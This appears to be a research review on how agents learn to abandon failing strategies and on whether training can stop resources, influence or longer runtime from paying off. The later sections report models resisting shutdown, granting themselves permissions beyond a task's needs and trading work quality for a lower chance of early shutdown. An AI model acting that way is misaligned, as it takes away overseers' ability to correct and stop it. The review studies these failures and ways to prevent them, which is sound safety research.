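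Wang, Kurth-Nelson, Botvinick and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal Cortex as a Meta-Reinforcement Learning System*, repeated this with a task that psychologists had given to people. The payoffs held steady for one half of the task (100 choices) and reversed every 25 choices in the other half (also 100), and either half could come first. With its weights frozen, the network adapted faster in the changeable half, as people had. About 37% of its memory units tracked how changeable the payoffs were.

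In a reversal task from the same study, only one of two targets gave a reward, and the rewarded target sometimes switched without warning. After the network encountered a change in one target's reward, it also updated its prediction for the other target before trying that target again. A simple model-free learner would have had to try the other target before updating its prediction.

Another of the 2018 tasks was a more direct test of this kind of inference. Each of two actions usually led to its own room, but one time in five it led to the other room. One room gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and occasionally these odds swapped. Suppose the agent takes the first action, ends up in the second room by accident and gets a reward. A learner that only repeats rewarded actions will take the first action again. The network tended to take the second action, which was more likely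 to lead back to that room. Although a model-free algorithm had set its weights, within a task the network behaved like a model-based learner, with the flexibility that the frozen CoinRun agents lacked.

Finding a better strategy may also mean accepting a lower reward for a while. In a 2016 experiment, one of ten arms paid 5 and the other nine paid 1. An eleventh arm paid at most 1, but the amount revealed which arm paid 5. The agent could pull five times. Pulling the eleventh arm first and then the best arm four times would earn an average of 0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55, while trying the ordinary arms one after another until it found the best would earn an average of 11. The trained network pulled the eleventh arm once and then switched directly to the best one.

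The training doesn't always succeed. In a harder task with pictures on a simulated screen, the agent had to learn which of two new images earned a reward. The best networks chose at random the first time and were almost always right afterwards, but only 14 of the 50 networks in the 2018 study reached that level.

### The Adaptive Agent

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) extended the method to a much larger range of tasks. The team trained an agent called AdA in a simulated 3D world where hidden rules could determine, for example, what happened when two objects touched. AdA had one to six attempts at each training task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds.

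The researchers then tested AdA on 1,000 tasks it had never seen. Its final score improved with more attempts on over 80% of them. In one hand-designed task, bringing the wrong pair of objects together made them disappear. AdA tried different combinations until it found the right one, then collected those objects more efficiently on later attempts. Across 30 hand-designed tasks, AdA improved at least as quickly as human players, though the players reported lag that may have lowered their scores.

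AdA adapted much better when it trained on tasks that a version of prioritized level replay had selected for high estimated regret than when it trained on random tasks. Level replay also worked better than a simpler filter that chose tasks by comparing AdA's scores with those of an agent that did nothing, and its advantage was larger when AdA had many attempts. The search methods described earlier can therefore correct particular habits and also help an agent learn to adapt.

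### Training language models across attempts

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a failed attempt gets no reward, even if it reveals what to do next time. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces LaMer, a method that can reward such attempts. A language model gets up to three attempts at the same game, and after each failure it writes a reflection to guide the next attempt. Training gives each attempt partial credit for later success, worth 0.6 if the next attempt succeeds and 0.36 if the one after that does.

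The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on two puzzle games and a simulated shopping site. The table compares LaMer with the strongest ordinary method they tried.

| Task | Ordinary training, first attempt | Ordinary training, within three | LaMer, first attempt | LaMer, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 44.1% | 42.4% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | 52.0% | 55.1% | 44.1% | 74.4% |
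| Webshop | 73.4% | 75.2% | 67.8% | 89.1% |

The model with ordinary training gained very little from a second or third attempt. Its behaviour had become narrower, while the LaMer model kept more of the original model's variety. LaMer did worse on the first attempt in two of the three tasks, which is a disadvantage when there is only one attempt. Both methods used the same number of attempts in training, but LaMer took about twice as long because its attempts had to run one after another.

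LaMer started every attempt from the same position in the same game, so it taught the model to abandon a plan that had just failed. That may be easier than abandoning one that had worked for a long time. *MAGE* (2026) trains language models against a varied pool of opponents, which comes closer to a setting where payoffs shift. *Meta-TTL* (2026) keeps the model's weights fixed and improves the instructions that guide its learning between attempts.

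### Do language models persist without this training?

*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) gave GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5 and DeepSeek 100 choices between two arms. With the least random settings, the models switched arms after only 1% to 10% of losses. The paper calls this rigid, but each arm's chance of reward never changed. When one arm gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 earned more than 73 rewards, close to the average of 75 from always choosing the better arm. When both arms gave a reward 25% of the time, staying with one did not reduce the expected reward. The experiment does show that the models seldom check alternatives, which would lose them rewards if the chances shifted.

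People switch readily when a missed reward clearly signals a change. In a task where choosing the correct option always earned a reward until the two options reversed, *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (2025) reports that people switched after 96% of missed rewards and macaques after 71%. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments, on a task that reversed halfway through. Centaur's preference for the old option fell only slightly on average, and in some runs it didn't fall at all. Its training data had included a reversal task, but people repeat their choices so often between reversals that a model can predict them fairly well just by guessing that they will repeat their last choice.

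Psychologists also use the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person must discover whether to match cards by shape, colour or number. The rule changes without warning. Continuing to use a rule that feedback has ruled out is called perseveration. Three studies from 2025 disagree about language models:

- *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* found more perseverative errors than other errors.
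- *Strong Memory, Weak Control* found that all its models were well below human accuracy, and that their perseverative errors didn't decline as they spent longer with a new rule.
- *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* reached the opposite conclusion for models that can process images.

Some of the disagreement may come from how the test is designed. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) varies how many cards are ambiguous. If a card matches under both the old rule and the new one, a correct answer doesn't reveal that the rule has changed.

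### When a tool silently stops working

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) describes a more realistic test. Four language models worked through 90 scheduling requests with three interchangeable groups of tools, only one of which was reliable at any time. The reliable group could change after requests 15, 40 and 65, and the only sign of a change was that calls to the old tools began to fail. Some runs had no change at the later points, which showed how the models behaved when they didn't need to adapt.

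In one condition, Ye added an instruction to reuse the tool that had worked most recently and to switch groups after a failure. The table shows how often the models never used the reliable group after a change that made a previously unreliable group the reliable one. It also gives an accuracy score, which is the product of the shares of calls that went to the reliable group after each change.

| Model | Reliable group unused: ordinary prompt | Reliable group unused: added instruction | Accuracy: ordinary prompt | Accuracy: added instruction |
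|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 18% | 0% | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 36% | 0% | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 34% | 44% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 61% | 52% | 0.25 | 0.32 |

GPT-5.5's low score with the ordinary prompt is misleading because the model often called several groups at once, which lowers the score but usually still completes the request. Much of its improvement with the instruction came from dropping these extra calls. DeepSeek-V4-Pro behaved more like an animal with a habit. In many runs it committed to one group early and stayed with it after that group failed. The instruction corrected this, so the model could follow a switching policy but didn't adopt one unprompted. The two weaker models barely benefited.

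Seeing the record of a failure sometimes makes an agent more likely to repeat it. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) studied six language models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, which chose among four possible tool calls. The probability of choosing the failing call rose from 0.06 to 0.54 once that call and its error message were in the transcript. Most of the increase remained when Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement. Gumaan attributes 83% of the effect to the presence of the call's text, which the models tend to copy.

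In Gumaan's experiments, telling the models not to repeat a failed call didn't help. Deleting the failed attempt made repetition worse, because it returned the model to the situation that had produced the mistake. Replacing the call with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect. LaMer's results fit this pattern. The model solved 80.5% of MineSweeper games when its memory held only its reflections, and 74.4% when it also held the earlier moves. Jiang and colleagues suggest that reflections alone gave more focused guidance. Larger models may copy less, so Gumaan's figures may not hold for them.

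### The agent has to see that it is failing

All of these methods depend on feedback during the task. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from their 2016 network's input, the network did no better than chance on every bandit problem. Many habits produce no such feedback. An agent that collects a spare key still opens its chests, and under contingency degradation the rewards keep coming whatever the agent does. In both cases, the agent would have to skip the habitual action occasionally to discover that it wasn't needed.

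Language models have similar trouble on long tasks. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a survival game, most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors but did much worse when no error prompted them to act. Ten of the tested configurations learned to farm, but none cooked more than one basic type of meal. *UltraHorizon* (2025) found that agents tended to get stuck in early assumptions and narrow strategies on tasks that could take more than 400 tool calls.

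Noisy feedback causes the opposite problem. In the two-arm example with a 5% chance of a swap, the ideal learner switches after two losses in a row. The good arm produces two losses in a row about once every 30 choices, so the learner sometimes leaves it by mistake. An agent that switched after every loss would leave it every five choices on average. Training can also make an agent keep working for too long. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) found that models trained on longer runs were better at recovering from errors, but some kept correcting scripts that already worked and broke them.

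### Changes that training left out

An agent learns to handle the kinds of change it met in training. The ideal learner for the two-arm task assumes that one arm is always good. If both arms stopped giving rewards, it would switch after every loss and never look for a third option. In Wang and colleagues' 2016 experiments, networks trained on pairs of arms whose payoffs always added up to 1 learned to infer one arm's payoff from the other's. They therefore did worse on arms with unrelated payoffs than networks trained on such arms. AdA failed a task that people could solve. The task required using one object to move another, which was extremely rare in AdA's training.

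Some evidence suggests wider transfer. Jiang and colleagues trained models on four kinds of household chore in a text game and tested them on two others. Models trained with LaMer succeeded on 81.0% of tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1% for ordinary training, and on 50.2% of tasks that involved moving two objects, compared with 36.0%. The new chores took place in the same game and shared many steps with the old ones, so this is closer to transfer between similar means than to transfer between unrelated ones.

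### What the agent pursues when nothing has failed

Dropping a strategy during a task doesn't change the weights. In RL², the agent starts each new task with an empty memory and whatever preference its weights give it. An agent that had learned to run right first and look for the coin afterwards would run right first in every new level, no matter how often it had turned back before. This habit does little harm if the agent can turn back, but a lot if the first mistake is irreversible.

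Training also determines what the agent treats as a failure. Suppose it trains in mazes where the usual route to a key is sometimes blocked, but every key opens a chest. It could learn to find another route whenever it can't reach a key. In a maze with spare keys, it would use the same skill to collect keys it doesn't need, which would make it better at pursuing the proxy goal of collecting keys. None of the experiments above tested for this. To discourage this behavior, designers would need to include tasks in which the keys themselves stop being useful, and give the agent a way to find that out.

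## Can training make gathering resources or influence fail to pay off?

A key in Keys and Chests has one use, so designers can make it useless by removing the chests. Money, computing power, time and influence over people help with nearly every task. Gathering resources and influence is therefore called an instrumentally convergent goal, meaning it is worth pursuing for the sake of many different final goals. An agent that gathers them usually does better, so training usually rewards gathering them. Levels where gathering them loses reward will be rare unless designers build them on purpose.

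### Why most goals favour keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of this idea in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leaves it in one state permanently, or enter a room where it can settle in either of two states. Assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these three states in every possible order. The highest reward is in the room in four of the six orders, so an agent that wants the best long-run reward should usually enter the room. If the room had nine states, the agent should enter it in nine cases out of ten.

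Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the best result an agent could achieve from there, averaged over many reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state can expect a reward of 1/2, while an agent that can choose between two can expect 2/3.

The theorems apply to agents that act optimally in an environment with a finite number of states. They also require one of two choices to offer a copy of all the other's options, differing only in the labels on the states. "Most" means most ways of rearranging the same rewards among the states, with each arrangement counted equally. Under these conditions, Turner and colleagues prove that agents maximizing their long-run average reward tend to avoid shutdown, but only conjecture that such agents also tend to accumulate resources.

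*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) extends the argument to goals an agent might learn. Rearranging a goal's rewards for states that never occur in training doesn't change how well the goal fits the training. So most of the goals that fit may favour avoiding shutdown in a new situation, even if none of them did in training.

### A recent criticism

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that these results don't show that AI systems will seek power over people. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. An agent could likewise find a resource useful without being willing to do anything to get it.

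Thorstad also questions the counting. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, so designers could make agents harmless just by adding a Dreamland. If instead a sensible agent would value all of Dreamland's states about equally, then counting states is also a poor way to predict whether it would avoid shutdown.

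The extension to trained agents has a similar weakness. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad objects that the extension treats every goal that fits the training as equally likely to be learned. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino one, even if its training included no albino snakes. The CoinRun agents that learned to collect coins well outside their training range support this point. But inductive bias can also favour the wrong goal, so the objection doesn't show that trained agents are safe.

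Thorstad is less convincing on Keys and Chests. He suggests that a language model is unlikely to make the same mistake of hoarding keys, because it can explain why that is pointless. But the language model in the grid experiments described earlier sometimes picked up a useless key, even though its prompt explained what keys were for.

If extra resources increase the reward in most training tasks, training will reinforce gathering them, regardless of what proportion of all conceivable goals they would serve.

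### Making resources useless or costly

The simplest option is to provide more of a resource than the agent could use, as in a maze with spare keys. The agent could learn to stop once it has enough, but only if gathering more lowers its reward. When the agent doesn't know how much it will need, a small reserve is reasonable and isn't evidence of a bad habit. For example, if fetching another unit lowers the reward by 0.02 and running out lowers it by 1, the agent should fetch the unit whenever the chance of needing it is above 2%.

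The environment could also make resources decay or take them away, which could teach an agent to gather them only shortly before it needs them. But this could also encourage hoarding. If a task requires four units and half of any stock disappears before the agent can use it, the agent has to gather eight. If the agent can hide its stock or block the removal, training may reward it for doing so.

A direct penalty gives a stronger signal. In Shen's experiments, a penalty stopped a language model from breaking a request limit for profit, without discouraging it from making extra requests when they were permitted. But the instructions stated that limit. Without a stated limit, designers have to decide how much is too much. Penalizing every unit gathered also discourages the agent from gathering what it needs.

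Designers must also measure whatever they penalize. MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 benchmark built from text adventure games, was an early attempt to measure power. Its power score adds up physical energy, money, effects on well-being and social influence, according to *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025). *AI Deception* (2023), a survey, reports that agents trained only for reward achieved the games' goals best but also had the highest rate of unethical behaviour. If designers penalized such a score, an agent could learn to gain influence in ways the score doesn't count.

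Another option is to make the reward independent of what the agent holds. Giving no points for leftover money removes one reason to collect it, but money is still valuable if it helps the agent finish the task. Removing that reason too would require the agent's chance of success to be the same however much it held. If gathering also has no downside, training neither encourages nor discourages it, so an existing habit could persist.

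### Equal pay for short and long episodes

Time is useful for almost any goal, and an agent that earns more reward in longer episodes has a reason to avoid being shut down. Ordinary discounting doesn't make an agent indifferent to episode length. *ProCredit* (2026) points out that adding a turn that changes nothing delays every later reward, so a long success earns less credit than a short one. In its experiments, discounting shortened agents' attempts at every level of difficulty.

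*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between episodes of the same length. Such an agent would prefer a good short episode to a bad short one, but would have no preference between a short episode and a long one. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent would never accept a worse result at each length to make one length more likely. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) first tested a training method for this on simple agents in grid games.

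Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, applied it to neural networks. In one of their games, the agent has two time steps, enough to reach a coin worth 2. If it presses a button, it gets a third step and can reach a coin worth 4 instead. An ordinary reward would teach it to press the button every time. The new method, called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories), instead gives the reward

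λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here c is the value of the coins collected and m is the highest value possible for an episode of that length, so collecting the best available coins makes c/m equal 1 in both short and long episodes. The other factor discourages the agent from always choosing the same length. The agent plays the same game many times, and a is the number of times it chose its current length before attempt i. The number of available lengths is k, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

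Cullen and colleagues set λ to 0.9 and ran 32 attempts per game. An agent that always chose the same length and collected the best coins would earn about 0.50 per attempt on average, while one that chose between two lengths at random would earn about 1.02. Alternating would earn slightly more, but the agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it has to choose at random. The researchers treat random choice as evidence that the agent doesn't prefer either length.

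The researchers measure how randomly an agent chooses between lengths by the entropy of its choices, which is 0 if it always chooses one length and 1 if it chooses each of two lengths half the time. They also measure usefulness, the share of the best possible score that the agent achieves for the length it chose. In unfamiliar grids, agents trained with DReST scored about 0.75 for entropy and 0.74 for usefulness, while ordinary agents scored 0 and 0.64 to 0.67. Ordinary agents did better on the training grids, so randomness may have helped the DReST agents on unfamiliar ones by preventing them from memorizing routes.

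### Paying to stay on for longer

An October 2026 update to *Towards shutdownable agents* replaced the earlier language-model results, which partly reflected the order of the answer options. The researchers trained four models on 2,048 written questions about when to be shut down and how well to do a task. They then tested whether the models would accept lower-quality work in return for a better chance of running longer.

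In one example, a model has a 65% chance of being shut down early, with its work scoring 3, and a 35% chance of being shut down late, with its work scoring 9. Its expected score is 0.65 × 3 + 0.35 × 9 = 5.1. It can spend time on a script that cuts the chance of early shutdown to 25%, but its work then scores only 1 if shutdown is early and 7 if it is late. This raises the expected score to 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 7 = 5.5. However, the work is worse whether shutdown comes early or late, so a model with no preference about when it is shut down should not spend time on the script.

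The table shows how often the models accepted such offers. The last two columns come from a second test in which accepting raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points.

| Model | Ordinary reward | DReST | Small gain: ordinary reward | Small gain: DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
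| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

DReST consistently reduced the rate, but the models still accepted most offers in the main test. Random answering alone doesn't explain the reduction, because making Qwen's answers more random would move its rate towards 50%, not below it. The DReST models still changed the shutdown time in 95% to 100% of cases where doing so improved the work or didn't make it worse.

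Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether models gather resources, because one of the offers was to request extra computing priority. But the models only answered questions about what they would do. Even a model with no preference about length would have a reason to gather resources that improve its work in the time it has.

This measure of usefulness also leaves out what the agent loses by stopping early. In the coin game, an agent that always presses the button collects 4, while one that presses it half the time collects an average of 3. Thorstad points out that this loss can grow without limit as the later coins become more valuable. But with two equally likely lengths, the loss can't exceed half of what the longer episode offers. Thornley argues that agents without a preference about length can still be useful in practice, because in uncertain environments they would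 work well for however long they ran. Cullen and colleagues plan to test this.

### Useless only in odd situations

An agent that encounters useless resources only in unusual environments may learn only that they are useless there. For example, it might leave surplus coins alone in a training game but gather all the computing power it can when it does real work. Training could do little to correct this, because gathering more would still help the agent in ordinary tasks.

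The best remedy is probably to vary how useful a resource is within ordinary tasks and to give the agent visible signs of when it needs more. The agent can then get the most reward by working out how much is enough, rather than by recognizing a type of environment.

For example, designers could give an agent a budget of 100 units of computing power to analyse a data file. It can request another 60 units, but this delays other people's work and reduces its reward. The agent can see how many rows the file has and can process a small sample to find out how much computing power the rows need.

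| Rows | Units needed per 1,000 rows | Total needed | Is the budget enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2 | 40 | Yes |
| 20,000 | 8 | 160 | No |
| 80,000 | 0.5 | 40 | Yes |
| 80,000 | 2 | 160 | No |

The agent has to combine the size of the file with the units needed per 1,000 rows. It can't rely on either alone, because each size appears once with enough computing power and once without, and a figure of 2 units per 1,000 rows appears in both kinds of task. The wording of the task and the type of file should vary independently of the answer, so that neither becomes a shortcut.

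Suppose finishing the analysis earns a reward of 1, running out of computing power earns 0, and requesting more subtracts 0.2. If the budget is enough in half of the tasks, three policies earn the following rewards, ignoring the small penalty for processing a sample.

| Policy | Budget is enough | Budget is too small | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always request more | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Never request more | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
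| Request more only when needed | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Always requesting more loses only 0.1 on average, so the habit could survive an optimization error of that size, while never requesting more loses 0.4. If the budget were enough in 80% of tasks, each mistake would lose 0.16, and training would discourage both equally. The penalty for a request should reflect a real downside, though, because an invented one could teach the agent to be too frugal elsewhere.

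The agent will sometimes be unsure whether it has enough. With a penalty of 0.2, it should request more whenever the chance of running out is above 20%. A fair test would compare its requests with this rule instead of counting every unused unit as a mistake.

Some developers already vary computing budgets during training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model that receives an effort setting that limits how much text it may generate on a task. If the model reaches the limit before finishing, it gets no reward for correctness. Among equally correct answers, shorter ones get more reward. This trains the model to work within a budget, but not to judge whether to ask for a larger one.

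Varying computing budgets may not teach an agent anything about money or influence. Designers could check this by training with limits on computing power and storage, then testing with limits on money and access rights. Influence will be the hardest to include, because there is no direct measure of how much people trust an agent or depend on it. An ordinary task also can't offer the agent control of a large company, so its behaviour when offered such control would depend on how far it generalized from much smaller opportunities.

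### What current models do

Two recent studies measure how often language models show behaviour associated with gathering power. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tests a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at different stages of its training, using the same 76 prompts each time. The prompts cover subjects such as avoiding shutdown, hacking and self-copying. Another language model judged whether the answers contained reasoning of this kind.

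| Stage of training | Share of answers | Number out of 76 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% | 19 | 16% to 36% |
| After preference tuning, before reinforcement learning | 38.2% | 29 | 28% to 49% |
| Step 200 of reinforcement learning | 46.1% | 35 | 34% to 58% |
| End of reinforcement learning | 11.8% | 9 | 5% to 20% |

Much of the rise came before reinforcement learning began. The further rise to 46.1% is only six answers and could be due to chance, but the later fall is much larger. A second judge agreed with the first on 88% of answers from the final model but on only 55% at the peak, so the peak figure is especially uncertain.

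Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for correct answers to problems a program could check, such as maths and coding. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that this may have narrowed its behaviour around the kinds of reasoning that earn reward. Such tasks offer few chances to gain resources or influence, so the fall doesn't show what would happen if gathering them often earned reward.

Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, tested what models do rather than what they write. They gave each of seven models 400 tasks in managing a Linux computer. For each task, they defined the minimum resources and permissions needed and looked for behaviour that went beyond that minimum. For example, a model asked to create an account that could only read log files might also give itself full control of the computer.

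The rates ranged from 0% to 5.56% after correction for errors by the language model that judged the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, and it often started on later tasks before anyone asked it to. Azarm and colleagues attribute some of its behaviour to hallucination. Before correction, the average rate for gathering resources was 0.87%. Newer models have since been released and may behave differently.

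Power-seeking was more common in longer attempts. The judge flagged 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. Longer attempts offer more opportunities to do something unnecessary, and they tend to involve harder tasks, where extra access may seem more useful. A low rate on short tasks could therefore underestimate the rate on long ones.

The wording of instructions can also greatly affect whether models resist shutdown. Thorstad describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which three leading models kept solving maths problems in 88% to 95% of cases after learning that the next step would shut them down. In a follow-up by other researchers, three leading models stopped resisting once the instructions explained exactly how to comply. Some of the resistance may therefore have come from confusion about which instruction mattered more.

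Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) distinguish a model's tendency to do something from its ability to do it in *Lessons from a Chimp*, and call for proper control conditions in such research. The OLMo-3 and SysAdmin studies measure tendencies. Neither study trained a model on tasks where extra resources were sometimes useless, or compared a model's behaviour on tasks that differed only in whether it had enough resources. None of the experiments described here tests the compute-budget design, or anything close to it, at scale.

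### The cost of undervaluing resources

Training can also make an agent gather too little. In the computing example, an agent that never requests more fails every task whose budget is too small. SysAdmin shows why a low rate of power-seeking isn't enough. Grok 4 Fast had a rate of 0%, but it usually gave up on difficult tasks after four or five turns and completed only 31% to 43% of tasks, depending on the instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 75% to 81% with a power-seeking rate of 1.03%. An agent that gives up early has fewer chances to seek power, so avoiding power-seeking didn't necessarily cause Grok's failures.

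Training models to reason more briefly is a closer comparison, since reasoning uses computing power. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that shortened three models' reasoning to 72–78% of its original length. Two of the models became slightly more accurate on average, but the largest became less accurate, as it did with every other training method in the comparison.

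The researchers trained the models only on maths problems, but the models' reasoning also became shorter on science and programming problems. The effect of training a model to use less can therefore spread to subjects not used in that training. To find out whether it has spread too far, designers would need to test an agent on tasks where it has too few resources as well as on tasks where it has more than enough.
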